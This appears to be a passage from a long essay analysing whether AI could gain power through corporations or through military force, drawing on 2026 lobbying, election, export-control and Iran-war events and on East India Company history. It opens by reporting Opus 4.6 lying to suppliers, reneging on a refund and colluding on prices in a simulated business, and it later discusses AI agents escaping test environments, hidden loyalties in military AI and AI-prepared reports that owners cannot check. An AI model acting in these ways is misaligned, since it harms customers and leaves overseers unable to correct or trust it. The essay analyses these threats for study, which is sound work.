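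Opus 4.6 made some of its money by cheating. It promised a customer a refund, then decided not to send it because every dollar counted. It lied to suppliers about their competitors' offers. In a version of the test with several competing machines, it got rival AIs to agree on prices, which is a crime in many countries when real companies do it. This is weak evidence of how it would treat real customers, because Andon Labs had told it to do whatever it took to make as much money as possible, and it showed signs of having detected that it was in a simulation. But it does suggest that AI agents running businesses may become less likely to fail because they are gullible and more likely to get into trouble for cheating, as ambitious people sometimes do.

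A vending machine is also an easy business to run. It has one location, a few dozen products and no employees, and mistakes are unlikely to lead to lawsuits. In April 2026, Andon Labs tried something harder and put an AI in charge of a San Francisco shop with a three-year lease. The AI advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and chose whom to hire, but the workers' legal employer was Andon Labs, which has human owners.

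## Whether governments can still overrule AI companies

As long as an AI works through a company, a government that can control the company can also control the AI. It can fine the company, order it to withdraw a product or seize its servers. The corporate route therefore looks much less dangerous if governments still have this power over AI companies, and more dangerous if the companies have enough political influence to stop governments from using it. Public disputes between companies and governments tested this power in 2026, mostly in the United States.

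### Lobbying

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, barely lobbied the US government until 2024. The 2023 and 2024 figures below come from TechCrunch (2025), the 2025 figures from Bloomberg Government, and the figures for the first half of 2026 from digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
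|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $260,000 | $280,000 |
| 2024 | $1.76 million | $720,000 |
| 2025 | Nearly $3 million | $3.1 million |
| First half of 2026 | $2.2 million | $3.5 million |

The two companies' lobbying spending is growing fast, but it is small by Washington standards. In 2025 they accounted for about 0.12% of all federal lobbying spending. Meta, the owner of Facebook, spent $7.1 million in the first three months of 2026 (Fortune, 2026), more than the two companies together spent in all of 2025.

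According to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*, 26% of federal lobbyists worked on AI at least once in 2025, up from 11% in 2020. But many of their clients are hospitals, banks and other companies that use AI, and a hospital may want AI developers to pay for their products' mistakes. The increase therefore shows that many organizations care about AI policy, but it doesn't show that AI companies are getting the policies they want.

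The most likely example of successful lobbying is that of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for advanced AI. The US government had blocked it from selling its most advanced chips to China, at an estimated cost of $50 billion in sales. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that in 2025 Nvidia raised its lobbying budget from $640,000 to $4.9 million, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump several times. Trump relaxed the ban in July and lifted it in December.

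If lobbying caused the change, Nvidia gained about $10,000 in potential sales for every dollar it spent. But Trump also negotiated a share of the revenue for the government, so he may have wanted the deal for his own reasons. The meetings with Trump, which don't appear in the spending totals, may also have mattered more than the lobbyists did.

### Election money on both sides

AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on the November 2026 midterm elections, but they disagreed on what they wanted. The biggest super PAC network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its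 largest donors. By April, the network had raised more than $140 million, according to *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026).

Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions of dollars to an associated nonprofit, Public First Action, on the condition that none of it went to elections. That condition may not have made much difference, because money for other purposes lets a nonprofit spend more of its remaining funds on campaigns.

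Meta set up its own committees and gave them about $65 million, according to Sludge (2026). They concentrate on state politics, where legislators have passed most of the country's AI laws.

AI super PACs ended up spending $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The writer Molly White tracks this money, and White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, lists what happened in the closest races. These are the main ones in which AI groups had spent money:

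| Race | AI money | Candidate it helped | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million | Darline Graham (Republican) | Lost |
| Colorado 8th District | $1.6 million | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) | Won |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million | Mike Rogers (Republican) | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 | Rhett Marques (Republican) | Lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 | Susan Collins (Republican) | Lost |

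Groups that favor regulation supplied the money in Colorado and Alabama, and Leading the Future paid for the South Carolina campaign. (Stan puts the South Carolina figure higher, at $4.8 million.) Each side therefore lost at least one race it had spent money to win.

These results, however, are weak evidence that AI money doesn't help candidates, because all four losers in the table were Republicans in a year when Democrats won control of Congress. Some would probably have lost regardless of who paid for their advertising. But the South Carolina race suggests that the money could become a liability. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and on the same day voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

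Leading the Future mostly avoided such contests. It spent about $10 million on the general election, largely in safe seats where its candidates were very likely to win anyway. Spending this way can produce a high success rate without changing who sits in Congress. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) calculates that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC whose strategy the AI groups copied, backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favorite and in 10 of 18 competitive races. Fairshake's advertised success rate of about 92% combined the two groups.

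The money seems to have worked better in the primaries, at least at first. Shaw (2026) found that by early April, the industry groups had won nearly all the races they had spent money on. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Leading the Future's Republican arm paid for nearly half of the ads supporting one Texas candidate, who won his party's nomination. Fewer people vote in primaries, and party labels don't help voters choose between two Republicans, so a few hundred thousand dollars may have a large effect.

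This fits Culpepper's finding that business does best when few people are watching. By October, many more people were watching, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The public also can't easily see where the money goes. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarizing Sledge's reporting, says that the network paid more than $30 million to newly created Delaware corporations, which then paid for advertising, consultants and other services. Campaign Legal Center, an election law nonprofit, filed a complaint in May alleging that these companies hid who was really being paid. Leading the Future says its methods are legal. The Federal Election Commission couldn't rule on the complaint because it had too few members to vote.

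This didn't require an AI to deceive anyone. But an AI that wanted to pay political consultants through a company could use the same arrangement, and the agency responsible for checking would have the same trouble.

### Alex Bores and the $21 million primary

The AI groups spent more than a quarter of their money for congressional races on a single primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, was seeking the seat of a retiring congressman in one of the most Democratic districts in the country. He had worked as an engineer at the data company Palantir and quit over its work on immigration enforcement.

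Bores had also led the effort to pass New York's RAISE Act, which requires large AI companies to report on their safeguards against catastrophes that could injure more than 50 people. The companies' lobbying had already affected the law. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Leading the Future opposed the original bill and accepted a modified version, which the governor signed. The group still targeted Bores afterward, and he says its donors pledged $10 million to stop him.

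Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. Federal records suggest that Public First and its allies, who wanted more regulation, spent about $13 million defending him. Leading the Future told voters that Anthropic was buying a seat in Congress. One of Bores's rivals, Jack Schlossberg, told him he was caught in "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic." Bores replied that the dispute was about whether to regulate powerful companies, and that teachers and tech workers also supported him.

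On June 23, Bores finished second to another member of the Assembly, Micah Lasher. Leading the Future had defeated the man it wanted to punish, but Lasher had also supported the RAISE Act and campaigned on AI safety. Brad Carson, who runs Public First, had said "We win either way" a week before the election.

It is hard to say what either side got for its money. The side that spent more lost the race, but the winner supports the kind of law the other side was fighting. We also don't know whether the attacks caused Bores's defeat, because they made him much better known than most state legislators.

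The more important effect could be on people who weren't running. An Ohio legislator considering a similar bill now knows that its author could face $8 million in attack ads. Public First makes that threat less frightening by offering to pay for a defense, but then the legislator's career may depend on donors who include another AI company.

When an AI company supports regulation, it becomes harder to decide what would count as a defeat for the industry. If Congress passed a strict law with Anthropic's support, the public might have overruled AI companies, or one AI company might have beaten another. In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture by frightening people. A company could well support rules that burden its rivals more than itself. The RAISE Act is a poor example of this, though, because it applies to large developers,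 including Anthropic.

### What happened when governments gave orders

Governments had more success when they used powers they already had. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. Export controls restrict what companies can supply to foreigners, and the department can tighten them for a single company without asking Congress or going to court first.

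One department therefore achieved with a few days of paperwork what critics of the AI industry had failed to get from years of legislation. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes what has developed since. An executive order that month created a "voluntary framework" under which companies give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the article argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

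The withdrawal is the strongest evidence that a government can still overrule a leading AI company. It is also some evidence against MIRI's argument that a society that relies on AI will refuse to switch it off, since the government switched off two of the world's most capable models for nearly three weeks. But customers could still use Anthropic's older models or go to a competitor, so this was a much easier test than an order to withdraw every advanced model at once would have been.

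Such an order also works only if the company keeps the model on servers it controls, because a company cannot withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

The Pentagon had less success in forcing Anthropic to provide something against its will. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without a human. Early in 2026, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. That label, meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign enemy might use for sabotage, also threatened Anthropic's business with other military contractors.

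Anthropic sued. In March, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked these measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation under a different law.

The government could punish Anthropic but couldn't make it change its terms. It didn't need to, because OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon almost immediately. Competition between AI companies gave the state more power here, though Kulveit and colleagues argue that it also pushes firms to hand over decisions to AI. If only one company had made AI good enough for the military, refusing would have given that company a lot of leverage. Switching suppliers still took time. Agencies had six months to phase out Claude, and a military targeting system was reportedly still using it when the war with Iran began the next day.

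The dispute also shows why a government's power to overrule companies isn't always reassuring. The company set the limit on autonomous weapons, and the government wanted it removed. A state that wins every such dispute might be well protected against the corporate route but more exposed to the military one.

Europe relies on published rules. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

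These powers may soon get their first serious test. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, which might leave the Commission without authority over the tests. A company could also respond to a restriction by leaving the European market. That would protect Europeans from some uses of its model, but the company could still develop it in California.

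### Why Congress hasn't passed a law

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, and none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

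People who think the companies are too powerful can point to this record. As in Drutman's account of lobbying, companies that like the present rules only need to delay new ones. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. The public was turning against the industry during this time.

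But most bills fail even when nobody spends money to stop them. Only around 2% of the bills introduced in recent Congresses became law. If each of the three proposals had that chance, there would be about a 94% chance that none of them passed. Some of them are also very new, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft.

Leading the Future hasn't got the national rulebook it wants either. In 2025, Republican leaders backed a provision to stop states from regulating AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws, but an order can't cancel them by itself, as an act of Congress could. Because Congress is deadlocked, laws like the RAISE Act still stand.

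This informal approach has also left a lot of power with the president. Without a law that sets out when the government may block a model, officials can be strict with one company and lenient with another, and outsiders may never learn why. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. AI companies might find it easier to influence a few officials in private than to win a public vote, so the informality that let the government act quickly in June could later help the companies.

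### Whose influence is it?

Identifiable people took almost all of the actions in this record. Andreessen and Horowitz donated money, Huang met the president, and Amodei's company refused the Pentagon. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) attributes more than $180 million in political donations to a small group of AI developers, executives and investors.

Some critics think corporate power is the whole problem. The linguist Emily Bender and three coauthors argued in a 2023 statement that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems." They objected to an open letter that warned of powerful digital minds because they thought it drew attention away from companies that were exploiting workers and centralizing power. In *Artificial Power* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology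 companies, similarly argues that talk of an approaching superhuman AI makes the industry's plans seem inevitable and distracts from the question of who benefits from them.

On this view, saying that "AI is gaining political influence" shifts responsibility away from AI's owners. If a bank uses software to reject loans, the people it turned down should complain to the bank, and a headline about what AI decided draws attention away from the bank. The critics are right about the election spending. Nobody has shown that an AI chose which candidates to support, and calling the spending AI's influence would obscure the role of some of the richest people in the world.

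We can sometimes say precisely who controls an AI company, as with Anthropic. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026) describes the plan in Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public. A group of trustees, who may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. A single share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, and the company's seven cofounders own that share through a holding company. They keep this control, even if they give away most of their wealth, until the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

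Public shareholders have almost no say in how Anthropic is run, and Claude has none. A government that wanted to change what the company does would know which people to summon. This concentration of control worries people who fear rule by a few founders, but it also makes it harder for an AI to take control through the formal rules, because it couldn't buy enough ordinary shares to outvote the founders, however rich it became.

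The formal rules determine whose vote counts, but the voters still have to decide how to vote. Kulveit and colleagues worry that owners will come to rely on AI for the decisions they nominally make. Suppose the founders have to decide whether to release a new model. An older model has run the safety tests, summarized the results and drafted the recommendation. Checking that work properly would take a team of experts four months, and a competitor plans to release its own model in three weeks. The founders could vote no, but they have little reason to unless they know something the summary left out.

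Checking samples of the AI's work would be only partly effective. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions a day for a company, 1% of them are bad, and managers check 20 at random. The managers would have about an 18% chance of seeing a bad decision in a day and about an 87% chance over ten days. They would probably discover a steady pattern of mistakes, as long as they could recognize one, but would probably miss a single decision that mattered more than all the others.

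Bender and AI Now could reply that relying on AI is also a choice managers make, and that they should answer for it. That is a good rule for assigning blame, but people can be responsible for an outcome without controlling it, as a driver who falls asleep is responsible for the crash. The critics' account is strongest while owners understand what their systems are doing, and it would not accurately describe a company whose owners no longer understood them.

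Governments could have the same problem. An official who uses AI to inspect a company's AI might approve a model with flaws that both systems missed. The official could have the legal power to block the model but never find a reason to use it.

The events of 2026 show that a large AI company run by humans can affect elections and win some policies it wants, but will still withdraw its best product when a government orders it to. Anthropic's employees carried out the June order, and nothing suggests that the models tried to stop them. These events didn't test whether the order would have worked against an AI with its own money and servers and an owner who believed everything it told him.

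Companies could start measuring how much their owners still decide. Many already test employees with fake phishing emails. An auditor could similarly slip 20 deliberately bad recommendations into the reports an AI prepares for a board and count how many the directors reject. If they rejected 18, the board would still be running the company in a meaningful sense. If they rejected only two, a government that summoned the directors would be questioning the wrong party, because the AI would in effect be making the decisions they voted on.

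## Whether economic power needs armed force behind it

A government can give a company orders partly because it has police and soldiers and the company usually doesn't. In 2003, Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia. He controlled the oil company Yukos and funded opposition parties. That October, armed agents arrested him aboard his plane. He spent ten years in prison, and a state oil company ended up with most of Yukos.

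One argument is that wealth alone can't give an AI lasting power, because ownership depends on enforcement. Owning a port is valuable because the police will remove anyone else who tries to run it. If they won't, an AI that grew rich through companies could lose everything. To keep its power, it would also have to control the people or machines that hold the weapons, or at least be able to count on them.

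In the bargaining model, a rich AI that cannot defend itself could lose most of its wealth. Suppose the AI owns $10 trillion in assets, and a government is certain it could seize them but would destroy $1 trillion worth in the process. The government would get $9 trillion by force, so in a negotiation it would let the AI keep at most $1 trillion.

The AI could improve its position without armed force by making the assets depend on it. If the ports and power stations would be worth only $2 trillion without the AI to run them, the government would let it keep up to $8 trillion.

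### Borrowing the state's force

Lawful owners can usually count on the state's force. Walmart has more annual revenue than most governments and no soldiers, yet nobody tries to take its stores by force. Governments usually protect even owners they dislike, because investors would avoid a country that seized property whenever it was convenient. Some companies get more than protection. In 1954 the CIA helped overthrow Guatemala's government after it had expropriated land from the United Fruit Company.

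This reply is strong when the threat comes from thieves or rival companies, but weaker when it comes from the state itself, as Khodorkovsky's case shows. Independent courts make seizure harder, but legislatures can change the laws that courts apply. An AI whose wealth alarmed most voters would have to keep winning political fights to stay rich.

80,000 Hours considers whether someone could become too rich for any government to overrule. In this scenario, one company or country monopolizes the best AI and outgrows everyone else until it has more than 99% of the world's resources. This would take about 30 years if it started with half of world output and grew 20% a year while the rest grew 3%. Governments might still exist but be unable to carry out any important decision the company opposed.

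The profile lists several things that make this less likely. For example, the leader would have to start with more than half of the world's output and stop its technology from spreading. It would also have to go those 30 years without being attacked by countries that could see what was coming, and a company would begin with almost none of the world's weapons. An AI on course for enormous wealth could therefore need protection sooner.

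### A trading company that raised an army

The English East India Company acquired both political influence and soldiers. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. Because the state could end the monopoly, the company paid for political support. In 1695, a parliamentary inquiry found that it had spent tens of thousands of pounds on secret payments, and Parliament sent the company's governor to the Tower of London. Three years later, Parliament let a rival company into the trade in return for a £2 million loan to the government. The old company bought a large stake in the rival, and the two eventually merged.

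In India, the company's soldiers began as guards for its trading posts. In 1757, Robert Clive led about 3,000 of them against the far larger army of Bengal's nawab, or ruler. Clive won at Plassey largely because one of the nawab's commanders, Mir Jafar, had agreed to hold his troops back. Bengal's leading bankers had backed the plot. The company then made Mir Jafar nawab, and he paid huge sums to the company and its officers.

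In 1765, after the company won another victory, the Mughal emperor granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect taxes from perhaps 20 million people in Bengal and neighboring provinces. The company could now pay soldiers with tax revenue and use them to conquer places that paid more taxes. By the early nineteenth century it had around 200,000 troops, more than the British Army had in peacetime. Men who returned from India with fortunes, whom people called nabobs, bought seats in Parliament.

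But the state started to take control within eight years of the grant. Famine killed at least a million people in Bengal in 1769 and 1770, and by 1772 the company couldn't pay its debts. It asked the government for help. In 1773 Parliament lent the company £1.4 million and used the Regulating Act to start supervising how it governed.

In 1783, ministers tried to bring the East India Company under much tighter government control. The company campaigned against their bill, King George III pressed the House of Lords to reject it, and the government fell. The next government passed a milder bill in 1784, which put the company's political and military decisions under a board of ministers but let it choose most of its own officials. Parliament later ended the company's trading business. After much of the company's Bengal army rebelled in 1857, Parliament transferred its territory and troops to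 the Crown in 1858.

This history mixes the two routes. The company used money to persuade Mir Jafar to stand aside and soldiers to win the tax revenue, and some of the proceeds bought influence in London. Someone watching only for lawful lobbying, or only for an invasion, would have missed much of what was happening. The company also gained an empire by 1800 without needing to plan one in 1600.

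The East India Company's history also supports the view that a state with its own army prevails in the end. The company's 200,000 troops gave it almost no protection against Parliament, because its directors and shareholders lived in Britain, where the police could reach them. Its officers were mostly British and wouldn't have fought their own country. The company also relied on the Royal Navy and needed Parliament to renew its charter every 20 years or so. An AI would not have these personal ties to a country. It would need data centers, which a government could reach, but it might keep copies of itself in several countries.

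The states that lost to the East India Company also had armies. Bengal's nawab lost because the company could pay part of his army not to fight. Britain was able to prevail over the company because the company depended on it for almost everything. The example is therefore reassuring only if human governments would be in Britain's position. If an AI needed nothing from those governments and could win over some of their forces, their position would be closer to Bengal's.

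Parliament's victory over the East India Company did not return power to the people the company had ruled. Britain governed them for another 89 years. The company's shareholders, however, kept receiving a 10.5% annual dividend until 1874, when the government bought them out at twice the face value of their stock. An owner who gives up armed force may therefore keep the money, which gives some support to the view that AI and humans could reach a peaceful settlement.

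### Soldiers who can refuse

Mir Jafar's troops helped decide a battle by staying out of the fighting, and soldiers have limited their own rulers in the same way. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed. Officials can also resist, since a ruler who wants to arrest 10,000 people needs clerks to find their addresses and guards to run the prisons.

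This check fails fairly often. 80,000 Hours gives examples of very small forces taking power: 150 soldiers in Gabon in the 1960s, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and only ten in Ghana in 1981. They succeeded because other troops didn't intervene, perhaps out of fear of bloodshed or uncertainty about who was winning. A coup can therefore succeed without the support of most of the army, as long as the rest doesn't oppose it.

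Automation could remove the check that human officers provide, because copies of one AI are likely to make the same choice. Suppose a plot needs 100 officers, and each has an independent 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is about 0.6%. If the plot instead needs 100 copies of an AI that all respond identically, with a 5% chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is 95%. Real officers influence one another, so their chance of keeping the plot secret would be higher than 0.6%, but the gap would still be large.

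An 80,000 Hours profile describes several ways someone could get control of an automated army. Developers might train the army's AI systems to obey the head of state even when an order is illegal. Someone might give the systems a secret loyalty that testing doesn't reveal, which they might then pass on to the systems that replace them. A country or company that was far ahead in hacking might take over many weapons at once. The profile is mainly about humans who seize power, but a misaligned AI could use hacking and hidden loyalties just as well.

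People would then have few ways to fight back. Strikes would no longer be effective, and an uprising would be much less likely to succeed if nobody in the army could change sides. An earlier version of the profile, 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs*, recommends requiring several independent authorizations before military AI takes extreme actions. The authorizations need to be independent because approval from three copies of the same model would be worth little more than approval from one.

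Automation could also protect a government from a rich AI. Some human generals can be bribed, as Mir Jafar was, but an army of machines that reliably obeyed the law would be much harder to buy. Whether automation helps humans therefore depends on whether they can verify what the machines will do, a problem that the owners of an AI-run company also face.

### How far armies already depend on companies

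If existing armies already depended on an AI, it wouldn't have to raise its own, as the East India Company did. The war that the United States and Israel started against Iran on February 28, 2026, shows how much armies already depend on AI. US forces planned their strikes with the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven works. The system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. When an officer selects a target, it suggests which unit should attack, from which direction and with what weapons. After the attack, it can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. The Pentagon began the project in 2017 to sort through drone footage, and the system has included Anthropic's Claude since late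 2024.

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by the White House's count, more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary critical of the Pentagon, reports that Maven supported almost all of the American strikes. In March, the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding.

"Supported" is vague, and accounts of what Claude did differ. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) describes Claude as one of the tools that generated and ranked targets. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude didn't create targets directly but helped intelligence officers identify points of interest. According to Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), it scanned and summarized documents. These accounts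 agree that Claude was part of the system, but not on how much it influenced the choice of targets.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he thought the military had followed this principle. He also said that Anthropic doesn't know exactly how the military used its models. The Next Web points out that if this is true, it is hard to be confident that the military followed the principle.

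Amodei may well be right in the narrow sense that a person approved every strike, but soldiers can act as a check only if they have time to object. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports a claim by Palantir's chief technology officer that planning 1,000 strikes for one day used to take 50 people two weeks. With AI, he said, one person can do it in four hours, which works out to about 14 seconds per strike.

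The figure covers planning, and others may have spent much longer choosing the sites on the list. Sankar denies that AI picks the targets. He also has a product to sell, so he may be exaggerating the speed. But if the figure is even roughly right, the operator can't be examining the evidence for each strike. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute warned that human approval could become little more than a "rubber stamp."

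This speed did not win the war. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Iran was still attacking US forces nearly nine months later. In July, the US commander had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Finding targets quickly falls far short of giving a country a decisive strategic advantage, even against a much weaker one.

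### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 182. The building had once been part of a military base.

The evidence that the United States hit the school is strong. The Associated Press (2026) reports that at least one American missile struck it, and The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Human Rights Watch (2026) found signs that the weapons were guided and accurate rather than stray. By early July, the administration hadn't directly accepted blame, and by November 26 the Pentagon hadn't released its findings.

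Whether AI contributed is much less clear. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they attributed to human error. Albergotti's sources agreed, saying that the compound was probably on a list the military had compiled over decades, and that analysts had missed changes visible in satellite images, such as new walls and a separate entrance. An internet search would have turned up the school, so more use of AI might have saved it. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noticed changes at the compound years earlier, but that others missed the note because the military's systems didn't share information.

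Later reporting gave AI a larger role. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, relays a Bloomberg investigation from September. Officials involved in the unreleased review told Bloomberg that old intelligence, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed to the strike. The newsletter's headline overstates this finding by mentioning only AI.

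These accounts could all be true. Analysts may have left an outdated entry in a database, and others may then have trusted a computer-generated list without checking it. There is no public evidence that an AI chose the school by itself or pursued its own goals. The case is better evidence that people can keep formal authority over decisions while contributing less to them.

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that the US command for the region has since tightened its procedures and used more AI to verify intelligence. That is sensible if the main problem was an old map, but it also means the military responded to possible overreliance on AI partly by using AI for more tasks.

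### What a supplier gets in return

By October, the Pentagon had replaced Claude with models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, and Sankar said the change hadn't affected operations. The East India Company had more leverage than any of these developers, because Britain in 1800 couldn't have replaced the company's army in a few months. Replacing Palantir might be harder, since its software connects everything else.

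A company that supplies the military can also gain the state's protection. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the US government defended one of Elon Musk's data centers in court by saying that his AI had helped to enable strikes on Iran. Humans own that data center and made that argument. But an AI with its own goals would benefit in the same way, because the state would have a military reason to keep its servers running even if the AI commanded no soldiers.

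### When states fight each other

In a war between states, AI could gain power by doing exactly what each side asked. Suppose two countries have missiles aimed at each other's launchers. One has officers review each strike for ten minutes, and the other lets AI approve strikes in ten seconds. The first country could lose many of its launchers before its officers finish the first review, so it would have a strong reason to shorten or drop the review.

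Both countries might prefer a treaty that kept humans in charge, but it would be hard to verify. Although inspectors can count missiles in satellite images, they can't easily tell whether the officer who presses the button is making a decision or just approving the machine's recommendation. A software update could also remove the officer overnight. Each country would have to trust the other not to do this in a crisis, which creates a commitment problem. 80,000 Hours cites a forecast of a 30% chance that a G20 country will field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030.

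Companies make this race cheaper for governments to join. A government that wanted nuclear weapons in the 1940s had to build an industry for them, whereas a defense ministry today can buy AI that businesses have already paid to develop. Money that firms spend on AI for accounting or customer service helps fund models that can also rank military targets. The corporate route could therefore speed up this form of the military route even if no company wanted a war.

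Suppliers also have a reason to advertise what their systems did. According to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026), Sankar predicted that people would remember Iran as the first large combat operation really driven by AI. Officials in Beijing may read such claims and conclude that they need similar systems.

AI could also help to start such a war by mistake. Walker (2026), in *AI-Generated "Intel" Nearly Sparked US War With China*, relays a report that a human analyst based an intelligence assessment on false claims from an AI model, and that the assessment nearly led to war between the US and China. One report isn't enough to establish how close the two countries came. If the report is accurate, the danger came from an ordinary error that the analyst passed on, with no autonomous weapon or hostile AI involved.

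In 1983, a Soviet early warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly decided that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. A faster system might not have given him the few minutes he had to think, or a reason to doubt the machine.

The pressure to automate varies by area. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Nobody can enforce that agreement, but both countries give up little by keeping it, because their missile submarines would survive a first strike and could retaliate hours later, so neither country has to respond within seconds. Governments could weaken the pressure in other areas too by building forces that are hard to destroy quickly.

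How easily humans could take back the decisions after the war would depend on how it ended. A winner with no remaining rivals might be able to retire its AI systems, provided they complied. If both countries survived, each would want the other to retire its systems first, and neither could be sure that the other had done so.

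## What makes one route likelier than the other

An AI that wanted power would have to suit its methods to its circumstances. Starting a war would probably be suicidal if it had no robots and a dozen rivals of equal strength. An AI that was a year ahead of everyone else and expected its developers to delete it within a month would have little reason to start a business.

Five conditions seem to matter most:

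| Condition | Favored route | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI capabilities grow very quickly | Military | One side can get far ahead before laws and markets adjust |
| Many rival AIs have similar strength | Corporate | An attacker would have to beat the other AIs as well as humans |
| AIs can coordinate in secret | Military | Many weak systems can act like one strong one |
| Robots can do little physical work | Corporate | An AI needs people to keep the power on |
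| An AI expects its developers to replace it soon | Military | It can't wait for slow gains |

### Speed, rivals and coordination

People who expect very different futures from AI often disagree mainly about how fast it will progress. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) sorts experts into three groups. The first expects fast progress and thinks whoever first builds superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage. The second also expects fast progress but thinks humans will lose control of the superintelligence. The third expects slower progress, with AI taking over many jobs while states, markets and human owners survive.

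Experts who expect fast progress usually think AI will soon do AI research itself, and that a small lead will therefore keep growing. If automated research makes progress ten times faster, a developer's six-month lead equals five years of progress at the old pace.

A large lead from rapid growth in AI capabilities is more useful in war than in business. An AI can't easily buy a country's railways in six months, because the owners have to agree to sell and regulators have to approve, but it might find a flaw in the software that runs them. If capabilities grow slowly, nobody gets far enough ahead to attack safely, and companies have decades to hand over decisions to AI and to notice mistakes. Slow growth therefore makes it more likely that AI gains wealth, but not necessarily that humans lose control.

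Competition favors the corporate route in two ways. It makes an attack harder, because rival AIs would have good reason to resist an AI that could shut them down too if it won. Competition between companies also pushes each of them to delegate more to AI, as Kulveit and colleagues argue. But it wouldn't prevent a war between states that each had a strong AI.

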